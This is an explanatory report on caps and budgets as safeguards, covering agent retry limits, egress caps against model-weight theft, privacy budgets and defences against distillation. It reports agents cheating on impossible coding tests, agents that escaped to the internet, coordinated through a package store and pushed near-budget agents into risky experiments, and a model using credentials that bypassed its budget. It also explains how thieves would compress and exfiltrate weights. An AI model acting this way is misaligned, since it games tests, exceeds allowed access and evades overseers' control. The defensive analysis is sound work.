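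More tries don't always lead to more cheating. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), an agent generated several possible actions at each step and a second model chose among them. A judge found cheating in 0.7% of successful attempts with this method and 0.9% without it. The agent wasn't responding to a failed attempt when it generated the alternatives, which may explain why the results differ from those of Hu and colleagues.

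### A retry cap compared with a way to stop

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested limiting submissions and giving models a way to stop. They changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Allowing several submissions with feedback instead of one raised the average cheating rate across the models from 33% to 38%. It also raised the success rate on the original, possible tasks from 80% to 83%.

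Whether a cap of one submission is worthwhile depends on how many tasks are impossible. If 100 of 1,000 tasks are impossible, the cap prevents about five cases of cheating but loses 27 successful results on the other 900. The cap would then be worthwhile only if preventing one case of cheating were worth more than five completed tasks.

Cheating fell far more in some models when they could submit a set phrase that asked for human help and immediately ended the run. It fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model, with what Zhong and colleagues call a relatively small loss of performance on the original tasks. It fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

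The researchers had already given the models strict instructions, adapted from a prompt that told them to stop if a test contradicted the task. But without the exit option, the models had to keep working for a fixed number of turns and received feedback on each failed submission. An instruction to stop may have little effect if the software prompts the model for another attempt.

Bouke cautions that the results don't show exactly why cheating fell. Models that would have cheated may have stopped instead, or having the option to stop may have made them less inclined to cheat. Zhong and colleagues didn't record stopping as a separate outcome, so their figures can't distinguish the two explanations.

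An exit also helps only if the agent takes it and the software carries it out, which didn't happen for the early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A retry cap is still a sensible backstop because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The cap can be fairly high if agents reliably stop. In the example of an impossible task with a 20% safe-stop chance, the escape probability stays below 5% even without a cap.

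Monitoring software can also end a run, which adds another term to h, but an alert ends a run only if someone acts on it. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, monitoring software alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test and found that agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

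### Agents that know their budget

An agent that knows how many attempts remain could stop early when success looks unlikely. *BAGEN* (2026) tested whether five leading agents could predict how much more of their budget a task would take. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept working on tasks that were likely to fail. Stopping early would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs.

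Knowing the budget can also make an agent's last attempts riskier, because an agent with little budget left has less to lose from a risky experiment. During the OpenAI incident, agents told one another how much budget they had left. Some looked for agents that had nearly run out and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks but help the group cheat.

This weakens the effect of a lower cap. Suppose the escape chance in the main example is 1% on every attempt except the last, when it rises to 5% because the agent knows it cannot try again. With six attempts, the escape probability is 7.0%, compared with 4.7% if the chance stayed at 1%. Cutting the cap to three lowers the first figure only to 6.0%, because more runs reach their last attempt, but lowers the second to 2.7%.

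The evidence is mixed on whether tighter limits encourage cheating. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and made two other puzzles harder in other ways. Cheating rose with difficulty for most models and games. But Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier coding tasks, perhaps because a model needs to understand a task before it can find a shortcut.

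Knowing its budget may also give an agent a reason to look for resources that don't count towards it. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, Claude Opus 5 found credentials for model calls that bypassed its budget and checked that its balance didn't change when it used them.

Bouke points out that if agents behave differently near their limit, an escape rate measured with one budget can't simply be applied to another. Ninety of the 102 evaluations didn't state whether the agent knew its budget. Bouke proposes testing each budget with and without telling the agent what it is.

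Hiding the budget would remove the incentive to gamble on a known last attempt, but an agent that doesn't know its limit may run out halfway through a change and leave a system broken. An operator could instead disclose the budget, reserve the final step for a report to a person, and switch off the agent's other tools for that step. The agent might still gamble on its last working attempt, so the operator would need to test whether this arrangement lowers the risk.

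## Limits on outbound data to protect model weights

The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test reached the internet through a gap nobody had noticed. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a computing environment, including through such a gap. AI companies use these limits mainly to protect model weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

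### Why size helps the defender

Most secrets are small, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. A page of English text takes about 3 kilobytes, so one terabyte holds more than 300 million pages. A company can therefore send out a lot of text under a limit that would make copying the weights very slow. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) state the principle in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than that, whatever method they use. Unlike monitoring software, the limit restricts theft without having to detect it.

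Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, proposes capping the total outbound data over a model's lifetime. If everything the model writes takes up less space than its weights, such a cap could make theft over the network impossible, even for an intruder who controlled every server. Greenblatt expected a company's best model to write at most 10 to 100 times as much text as it was trained on, because a company that needed more would do better to train a better model. That would put the model's total output within a few orders of magnitude of the size of its weights, and compression might close the gap. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful defence.

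A popular chatbot sends out so much text that a cap on outbound data may not protect its weights for long. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) imagine a service with 100 million daily users, each receiving ten pages of text a day. The service would send 3 TB a day, and the model's weights take up 3.6 TB. With a cap just high enough for the users, a thief could take the weights in about 1.2 days if they could use all of that traffic. The protection therefore depends on how much of the traffic a thief can use.

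### How long a theft would take

The time needed, in days, is

T = effective size of the weights / usable outflow per day

The effective size is the size of the weights after the thief compresses them. The usable outflow is the part of the permitted traffic that the thief can use to send them out. If the defender has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, the chance that a theft lasting T days finishes undetected is (1 − p)^T.

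Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and a thief can send out 10 GB a day. The theft takes 100 days, and with a 2% daily chance of detection, the thief has about a 13% chance of finishing unnoticed. If the thief can compress the weights 16-fold, the theft takes 6.25 days and that chance rises to 88%.

The limit gives little protection if detection is poor. Brown and colleagues assume a daily detection chance of 0.1%, which would let even the 100-day theft succeed about 90% of the time. A defender with a 2% daily chance of noticing a theft takes 50 days on average to do so, and one with a 0.1% chance takes 1,000 days. The limit has to make the theft last several times longer than the defender's average detection time.

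A thief could also move data more slowly to attract less attention. If halving the speed also halves the daily chance of detection, the thief gains nothing, because 200 days at 1% a day again gives about a 13% chance of success. Going slower helps only if it reduces the chance of detection by more than it reduces the speed. Brown and colleagues' model keeps the chance of detection fixed however active the thief is, so it leaves out this effect.

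### How far weights can be compressed

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model still has to run quickly. A thief can compress the weights further, accept some damage, and repair it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open Qwen2 models, which normally use 16 bits for each parameter (each number in the weights). They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

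| Model | Bits kept per parameter | Compression | MMLU score after repair | Original score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 70.5 |
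| 7 billion parameters | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The best result is a 1.6-point loss at 1.15 bits. The researchers describe this as 16-fold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The repair training used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the compressed weights had kept most of the model's knowledge.

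The 7-billion-parameter model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the experiment can't show whether larger models are harder to compress or this one needed more repair training.

The paper's larger ratios are extrapolations. Its 160-fold figure for Llama-3-70B is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. The researchers lacked the computing power to repair that model or test its abilities. Their estimates of theft times assume 32-fold compression. The nearest test was at 28-fold, where the small model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

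The compression ratio also depends on how the company stores the weights. If a 1 TB file uses 8 bits per parameter, reducing it to 1.15 bits compresses it only 7-fold, and the theft in the example takes about 14 days instead of 6.25. Compressing the weights takes computing power, which the defender might notice if the thief has to do it on the company's own servers.

A developer can train a model so that its weights are harder to compress, but in a test on another 1.5-billion-parameter model, this made them only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Even the upper figure would add only about 15 hours to a 6.25-day theft. Brown and colleagues had more success with a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use. It survived a short period of further training, though they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark could help a company identify a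 stolen model and find out where the leak occurred, but it doesn't slow a theft.

### Anthropic's egress limits

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate of outgoing data, on the environments that hold its model weights. They were among more than 100 security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic called them more experimental than the others. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an intruder who had compromised much of its systems. To set the limits, staff first had to find out what data was leaving and why, which also helped them detect suspicious traffic.

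By February 2026, Anthropic listed limits on outbound data first among ten notable controls, but claimed only that they made theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It didn't claim that its security would stop the most capable state attackers, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. The limits were still among ten listed controls in August, according to a security blogger's review, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version of Anthropic's report redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have important exceptions. Anthropic also hasn't given a figure for the limit in its descriptions of the control, and outsiders would need one to estimate how long a theft would take.

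Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a company-wide effort that began in April. This restricts where data can go, which complements an egress limit on how much data can leave. A short list of approved destinations leaves fewer routes for the limit to cover.

In 2025 Anthropic also wrote that it might eventually have to keep its weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and that egress limits were a step towards this. A year later it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October 2026 it had built prototypes to measure how much isolated networks would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

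### A cap enforced by hardware

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for a much stricter limit. It is a draft from a non-profit task force whose technical group includes security engineers from leading AI companies. Security Level 5 (SL5) means protection that could plausibly withstand the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

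Under the draft, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves" inside a network that has no outside connections. Hardware at each enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. This "hard cap" still holds if other defences fail or nobody detects the theft. A hardware limit is harder for an intruder to change than the withdrawal limits that thieves removed from prepaid cards.

The draft leaves the level of the cap to each company, which should base it on the size of the model and the attackers it expects. A company can calculate the cap by solving the theft-time formula for it. Suppose it wants the theft of a 1 TB model to take at least two years, even if the thief compresses the weights 16-fold and can use all the outgoing traffic. The cap is then 62.5 GB divided by 730 days, or about 86 megabytes (MB) a day. That is enough for about 2,900 people to receive ten pages of text each per day, which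 might suit a research department but not a public chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have research use in mind, because they expect the most valuable models to spend much of their time on research inside the company.

The draft suggests staying below the cap by moving data-heavy work into the enclave and sending out only what people need. The enclave could remove a model's reasoning before sending the answer, or combine many results into a summary. It could also send out a brief plan for an experiment and have less capable models outside carry it out.

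The worst false blocks would affect the company's own transfers of weights, which are as large as a thief's. Copying 1 TB to a second data centre at 86 MB a day would take about 32 years, so the draft requires companies to move anything that exceeds the limit on encrypted drives. This seriously hinders training one model at several sites, which normally must exchange large amounts of data throughout. The draft concedes that such training may be infeasible and offers only a speculative alternative, in which the sites exchange updates by drive once a day. The drives also bypass the network cap, so their safety depends on encryption and the people who handle them.

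### Compressing legitimate answers

A company can lower the cap without turning users away if it can send the same answers in fewer bits. Redwood Research proposes placing a copy of a weaker model, one whose theft would matter less, on each side of the boundary. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write. The inner side sends only the information needed to correct those predictions, and the outer side reconstructs the full answer. Words that the weaker model can easily predict require sending almost no data.

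Rinberg and colleagues measured how much this shrinks real chatbot conversations. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model reduced the text to 18% of its original size. Versions specialised by topic, such as programming or business, reduced it to 9%, or to 10% when software had to choose the version from the user's prompt alone. Solutions to competition maths problems shrank to between 6.3% and 7.3% of their original size, and to between 3.4% and 3.9% when the strong model first rewrote them as briefly as possible.

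The table applies these results to the earlier example, with a 2% daily chance of detection. It assumes that the company lowers the cap in proportion and that the thief's usable outflow shrinks with it.

| Weights | Outgoing text | Usable outflow per day | Days to steal | Chance of staying undetected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 1 TB | Uncompressed | 10 GB | 100 | 13% |
| Compressed 16-fold | Uncompressed | 10 GB | 6.25 | 88% |
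| Compressed 16-fold | Compressed to 9% | 0.9 GB | 69 | 25% |
| Compressed 16-fold | Rewritten, then compressed to 3.9% | 0.39 GB | 160 | 4% |

Compressing the answers without rewriting them offsets most of the time a thief saves by compressing the weights. Rewriting them more than offsets it, but users then get a shorter answer than the model first wrote. In the maths and coding tests, choosing the most compressible answers changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. The researchers didn't test whether the answers were still clear or useful for learning.

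Another tested method adapts the game Twenty Questions. A small model drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, a strong model replies, and the small model revises its draft. The small model can run outside the boundary, and the strong model can reproduce its questions inside, so only the ten replies have to leave. These take up ten bits, which is 0.06% to 0.4% of the size of a full answer.

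This recovered 23% to 72% of the gap on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones, counting only problems that the small model had failed and the strong one could solve. But much of the improvement came from the small model reconsidering its own work. On one set of school maths problems, it fixed 23% of its failures with the strong model's replies and 19% when it answered its own questions. On a set of competition problems, it did slightly better answering its own questions. The strong model could also see the correct answer when it replied, which it couldn't in real use. Ten bits from a strong model are therefore a poor substitute for its full answer.

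Compression can also fail if the inner and outer copies of the weaker model don't make identical predictions. Their predictions can differ because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations. One small mismatch can garble the rest of the answer, so a company would need a reliable way to detect the error and resend the text.

### Checking answers against the model

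A cap limits the total outflow but not the share of it that a thief can use. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, aim to reduce that share. They start from the premise that anyone with the weights, the user's prompt and the seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices) should be able to predict the model's answer almost entirely. An answer altered to carry other data will differ from what the model should have written.

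In this design, the company logs every request and answer, and a separate trusted server reruns a random sample. The server can't require an exact match because of the same rounding differences, so it estimates how likely each token would be if the answer had been generated honestly, and flags tokens that are too unlikely. Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the server can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time.

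The researchers tested the method on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest model, they limited the information that could leave unnoticed to less than 0.5% of the traffic, which would make theft at least 200 times slower. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. In the example with 16-fold compression, the usable outflow would fall from 10 GB to 50 MB a day and the theft would take more than three years, by which time the model might no longer be worth stealing.

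The paper gives the false-positive rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, so it is unclear how many false alarms this would cause. A million honest checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second, and a security team could carefully investigate only the smaller number.

The 200-fold figure also assumes that no one has tampered with the checking server or the logs, that the thief can't predict which answers the server will check, and that there is no other way out of the data centre. An egress limit doesn't need the first two assumptions, so it remains useful if an intruder gets into the checking server. While the checks work, compressing the answers adds little protection, because 0.5% of the original traffic is already less than the compressed answers would take up.

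Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype on its live service to check that answers come from a particular set of weights. As part of the project, it began digitally signing all its internal token traffic so that it can detect changes made in transit. The signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

### Images, speech and video

Text takes up so little space that other media can easily produce more data. Brown and colleagues estimated how much data an average user would receive from four kinds of service. The table uses their figures for the hypothetical service with 100 million users and 3.6 TB of weights. They assume a thief could use at most about one five-thousandth of the traffic.

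| What the average user receives each day | Data per user | Time to steal the original weights | Time with 32-fold compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

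Allowing for a single image a day cuts the time needed to steal the weights by a factor of about 50, more than the assumed compression does. A cap high enough for users to receive half an hour of video would hardly slow a thief. The video service is hypothetical, and real use varies a lot from person to person, but the rows differ so much that the estimates don't need to be exact.

A company can avoid much of this problem by keeping the language model and the media generators on separate servers. The language model would send out the script of a spoken reply, perhaps a few kilobytes, and a speech generator outside the boundary would turn it into several megabytes of audio. The cap on the language model's servers would then only need to allow for text. The generator's weights would be less well protected, so this works best if they are less valuable than the language model's. Separating the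 servers wouldn't help if a single model produces the speech or images itself.

### When the asset is small

The case for egress limits depends on the weights being much larger than the output the company needs to send. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and call for other controls where it doesn't hold. It is weakest for small, cheap models. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 14 GB, so at 10 GB a day an attacker could send it out uncompressed in a day and a half. Redwood Research points out that companies often build such models for heavy use, so the limit must also allow for more legitimate traffic. However, small models are usually less dangerous if stolen.

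An intruder who controls the servers may not need to steal the weights, because they could run the model there without safeguards and take only the results. Greenblatt considers this a serious problem but less harmful than losing the weights, since the company can end it by regaining control of its servers. Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its ordinary answers, which an egress limit permits.

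A company's research can be as valuable to a rival as its model weights, and it takes up far less space. A 50-page description of a new training method is about 150 kilobytes of text and might be enough to reproduce the method. Even the strict cap of 86 MB a day would let out more than 500 documents of that size. To protect secrets this small, the company has to control who can read them and check each file that leaves.

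## Limits on what many queries reveal

Checking each outgoing file separately doesn't help if the files reveal a secret only in combination. Suppose a company reports in March that its 50 staff earn a total of $3 million a year. One person leaves, and in April the company reports $2.91 million for the other 49. Anyone who knows who left can work out that they earned $90,000. Neither total reveals anybody's pay, so a check on each report alone would pass both.

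An operator who tries to block revealing combinations of queries has to foresee them all. The alternative is to add random noise to every answer and set a budget for how much the answers reveal in total. Differential privacy provides the unit for that budget.

### A price for privacy loss

Imagine two databases that are identical except that only one includes a particular person's record. A query is differentially private if its noisy results are almost equally likely with either database. Formally, for every set S of possible results,

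|ln(Pr[result in S with the record] / Pr[result in S without it])| ≤ ε

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy loss. With ε = 0.1, adding one person's record makes any result at most about 1.11 times as likely. To publish a count with this ε, a common method adds or subtracts a random amount that averages about 10. This hardly affects a count of 20,000 people, but it hides whether one person is among them.

The noise protects less when someone repeats the question. If each answer has fresh noise, averaging 100 answers reduces the typical error from about 10 to about 1. The privacy losses therefore add up, so 100 queries with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of 10.

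Simple addition assumes the worst case, in which every answer leaks as much as possible in the same direction. That is unlikely, because noise sometimes points the wrong way. If the operator accepts a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, a formula called advanced composition gives a lower total for many queries:

total loss = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

where k is the number of queries. For 100 queries at 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, the terms are 5.26 and 1.05, so the total is about 6.3 instead of 10. For fewer than 35 queries at this price, simple addition gives the lower figure.

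The table shows what these totals mean for a snoop who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that someone's record is in the database.

| Total loss | Most that the record can multiply a result's probability | Most certain the snoop can become |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 6.3 | About 550 | 99.8% |
| 10 | About 22,000 | 99.995% |

These totals are worst cases, and real queries usually reveal less. But a total of 6.3 is a very weak guarantee, so the better formula doesn't make 100 such queries safe. An operator who uses simple addition and wants a total of at most 1 can allow only ten of them.

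Resets weaken this budget as they do a spending cap. If the same database gets a new budget of 1 every day, the permitted loss over a year is 365. The operator can avoid this by giving each day's records their own budget of 1 that never resets, however long people keep querying them. The loss from a single clinic visit then never exceeds 1. Someone who visits every day can still lose up to 365 in a year, because each visit has a separate budget.

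### Advertisers with a shared budget

Web browsers may soon keep privacy budgets of this kind. The W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, is drafting one that would let advertisers measure whether their adverts lead to sales without tracking people from site to site. The browser remembers which adverts it has shown. When the user buys something, the shop requests an encrypted report, and a separate service combines many reports and adds noise.

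Before sending a report, the browser deducts the privacy loss from a budget for each period in which the user saw a relevant advert. If a shop requests a report at ε = 0.2 for a purchase worth half the maximum value, the browser deducts 0.1. If the user saw no relevant advert, it deducts nothing. Once the budget is empty, the shop gets blank reports.

The draft originally relied mainly on a separate budget for each advertiser. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate budgets can let more information leak than their limits allow, even if advertisers don't cooperate. One advertiser's results affect which adverts people see next, so another advertiser can learn something from the resulting data that its own budget doesn't count. The excess leakage can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

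A budget shared by all advertisers can also leak information if each still relies on a separate guarantee. For example, if many advertisers ask a follow-up question only when a first result is high, a newcomer who finds the shared budget empty can guess that the result was high. Tholoniat and colleagues therefore recommend a guarantee that covers everything all advertisers learn together.

Any website can draw on a shared budget, so an attacker can empty it to stop everyone else's measurements. In the study's tests, each advertiser could use 1 unit a day and the user's device had 8 in total. Someone who registered eight domain names could redirect a user through all of them in one visit, have each request a report, and use up the whole budget. Shops the user visited later would get blank reports, which would also bias their statistics.

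### Why a rate limit doesn't fix this

Limiting how many adverts a site may record, or how many reports it may request, would block legitimate sites rather than the attacker's. Most adverts never lead to a sale, and many sales have no matching advert, so most of these requests use none of the privacy budget. A busy news site could therefore reach the limit with almost all of its budget left. Each of the attacker's eight domains needs to record only one advert and request one report, so a limit low enough to stop them would stop all measurement.

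Limiting the privacy loss per hour fits the problem better and would stop a sudden burst, but an attacker could still use up the budget slowly through a tab that the user leaves open. A longer window would catch this, but attackers could then use up the limit to block honest sites. Small advertisers may also need their whole budget at once.

Tholoniat and colleagues instead tie the budget to what users do. In normal use, somebody sees an advert on one site and later buys something on another. The design therefore has one quota for each site that shows adverts and another for each site that sells things. A single click or other deliberate action can bring in only two or three new domains, so an attacker with a thousand domains still has to get real people to click many times.

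The browser deducts the loss from all the relevant budgets and quotas together, or from none. An attacker who includes one domain with an exhausted quota therefore gets no data from the whole request. Honest shops can lose data the same way. If adverts on two sites contributed to a sale and one site has used up its quota, the shop gets no data from either site for that day.

The researchers tested the design on real advertising records covering about 1.4 million devices. They gave a simulated attacker 25 domains and the visitors to the ten busiest sites. The table shows the median error in honest advertisers' statistics under different quotas on the sites that show adverts.

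| Quota per site | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.2% | About 5.5% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 20.1% |
| Shared budget only, no quotas | 5.2% | 48.5% |

A quota of 0.5 was too tight. It blocked 16.2% of reports and raised the error to 14.0% even without an attack. Quotas from 1 to 2 worked well with and without an attacker, but an operator could find that range only by testing both cases.

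The attacker in the table chose domains at random. An attacker who always knew which quotas had room left raised the error to 28.6%, still well below 48.5%. That attacker needed only ten domains, and having 100 made no difference. Having fewer visitors mattered more, and the error fell to 10.9% with sites ranked 41st to 50th in popularity. The design doesn't stop bots from faking sales, or protect honest sites that do business with malicious ones.

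The total of 8 came from advertisers' needs, not from a judgement about how much privacy users should lose. Tholoniat and colleagues estimated how much budget honest measurement would require on each device, and found that a total of 2 would cover the median device, 8 would cover 85% of devices and 32 would cover 99%. With a total of 8 a day, one day's activity on a device can make a result up to about 3,000 times as likely. That guarantee is weak by itself, but the actual loss is usually much smaller because the median device in the data had only two adverts and four sales.

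The W3C's draft has adopted the design, and the researchers have built it into a prototype for the Firefox browser.

### How many bits an email may tell an agent

A budget can also limit what an agent learns from text that an attacker may have written. Suppose a user asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email. The agent needs some information from the email to do the job, but if it reads the whole text, a hidden instruction could cause it to pay someone other than the caterer.

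*Trident* (2026) describes a system that divides work among three language models. A planner chooses actions but never reads untrusted text, a second model reads that text but can't act, and a third writes the task's rules before the email is opened. Software outside the models enforces those rules.

The planner sends the second model questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A question with n possible answers uses log₂ n bits of the budget, whatever the answer is. Whether the email contains an invoice uses one bit, and which of three known suppliers sent it uses about 1.58. Free text uses none of the budget because the planner never receives it, though the system can paste it into a message. A separate feedback budget drops by one bit each time the planner receives feedback on whether an action succeeded, if the attacker could have influenced the result.

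With an influence budget of β bits and a feedback budget of σ bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) different courses of action, if everything else stays fixed. The maximum is eight with 3 bits in total. With 32 bits in each budget, it is about 18 quintillion, which is too high to narrow down much what the agent will do.

Bits are also a poor measure of harm. One yes-or-no answer can trigger a harmful payment if the rules allow it, while 30 bits may only help the agent sort invoices.

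The researchers tested the system with four models on 45 tasks, most of which required the agent to decide what to do from text that contained an attack. They set the budgets high enough never to interfere, then replayed the records to estimate the effect of capping each budget at 32 bits. With GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the cap lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 54.2% to 49.0%. It lowered the share of successful attacks from 4.1% to 3.1%, assuming that the user approved every request. In 1,000 runs, the cap would prevent about ten successful attacks and lose about 52 completed tasks. That could be worthwhile for an agent with access to a large bank account, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

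With the other three models, the cap lowered the attack success rate from 3.4–4.8% to 0.5–1.8% and the share of tasks completed by 8 to 15 percentage points. All these figures are estimates, because a planner that was shown its remaining budget might have sent fewer queries.

*Trident* states that "the budgets did not bind in our runs" and attributes the results to the rules, user review and hiding the text. Without any defence, 68.1% of attacks on the GPT-4.1 agent succeeded. The system reduced this to 4.1% before any cap applied, and to zero if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. The budget is therefore a backstop for users who approve every request.

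Caps based on normal use reduce task completion less. The researchers also set each budget high enough to cover 95% of successful runs without an attack. Depending on the model, the influence budget was 39 to 88 bits and the feedback budget was 10 to 23 bits. With these caps, the replayed agents' task completion rate fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, and the attack success rate fell by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

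### Copying a model through its answers

Nobody has an equivalent of ε for how much of a model's ability others can copy from its answers. AI companies routinely make cheaper versions of their own models by training new models on the originals' answers, which is called distillation. A competitor can also distill a rival's model by asking it many ordinary questions, and egress limits allow this.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying its Claude models through distillation, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, which add up to about 16.6 million.

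The average is about 670 exchanges per account. A developer who sends 40 requests a day would pass that in 17 days. To hold 24,000 accounts to a million exchanges in total, Anthropic would have had to limit each one to about 42. Some accounts were much busier, though. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and if that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes larger campaigns and gives dates for some, which makes it possible to estimate daily rates.

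| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

A cap of 100 exchanges a day would have cut Alibaba's peak by almost 90%, but the average Xiaomi or Moonshot account would never have reached it. Alibaba could have restored its volume with about 30,000 accounts, and one reseller network in the February report ran more than 20,000 at once. Honest users would also reach the cap, since a coding agent that makes 50 calls per task would have to stop after two tasks a day.

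Judging the content of each request wouldn't reliably help either. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, showed them the answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Those requests looked like ordinary use because real users had written them.

### Identity checks and pooled counts

As with split cash deposits, counting queries works better if the person splitting them can't easily switch identities. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of reselling or of access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. The February measures included stricter checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had used most often.

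Identity checks and caps strengthen each other. If a convincing false identity costs $20 and each account makes 670 exchanges, the check adds only 3 cents to the cost of each exchange. A cap of 50 exchanges per account raises that to 40 cents. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest users, but it misses any fraudulent account that behaves normally.

Copiers can also avoid opening accounts. Resellers use access keys stolen from real companies, which may already have passed an identity check. MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of conversations from firms that had saved them while passing requests to Claude. A limit on new accounts has little effect on data already collected.

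The company can instead add up the use of accounts that seem to belong together. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and ban them together. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If a company counts such a pool as one principal, it may combine the use of several customers of the same reseller.

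Most existing defences look at one account at a time, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026). It tests detection across whole populations of users in which as few as 0.5% of accounts work together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares all the traffic in a period with normal past traffic, which can reveal copying even when the copier mixes in harmless requests. An alarm about the traffic as a whole doesn't identify the accounts responsible, so the company still has to find them before it can ban them.

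Pooling also creates new false blocks. A class of 300 students working on the same assignment will send similar questions at similar times, and so will the customers of a small software firm that puts the same instructions at the start of every request. If the provider treats either group as one principal with one person's cap, it will block the group almost immediately. A business can avoid this by registering its users as a group and agreeing on a higher limit, but a copier with a shell company can apply for a higher limit too.

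*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a way to make extra accounts less useful to a copier, even when the company can't tell who is behind them. Each account gets answers with the same probabilities as the original model's, so an honest user loses nothing. But the method arranges the answers so that adding accounts no longer improves the copier's model at the usual rate. If this works against real copiers, it would reduce the benefit of splitting queries across accounts.

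### Making each answer less useful

Anthropic's recent progress seems to come largely from reducing what a copier learns from each exchange. Copiers particularly want the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In the company's own test, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a set of programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. These figures come from *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's October announcement. An exchange that exposes the full reasoning should therefore use more of a budget than one that shows a summary, though nobody knows how much more.

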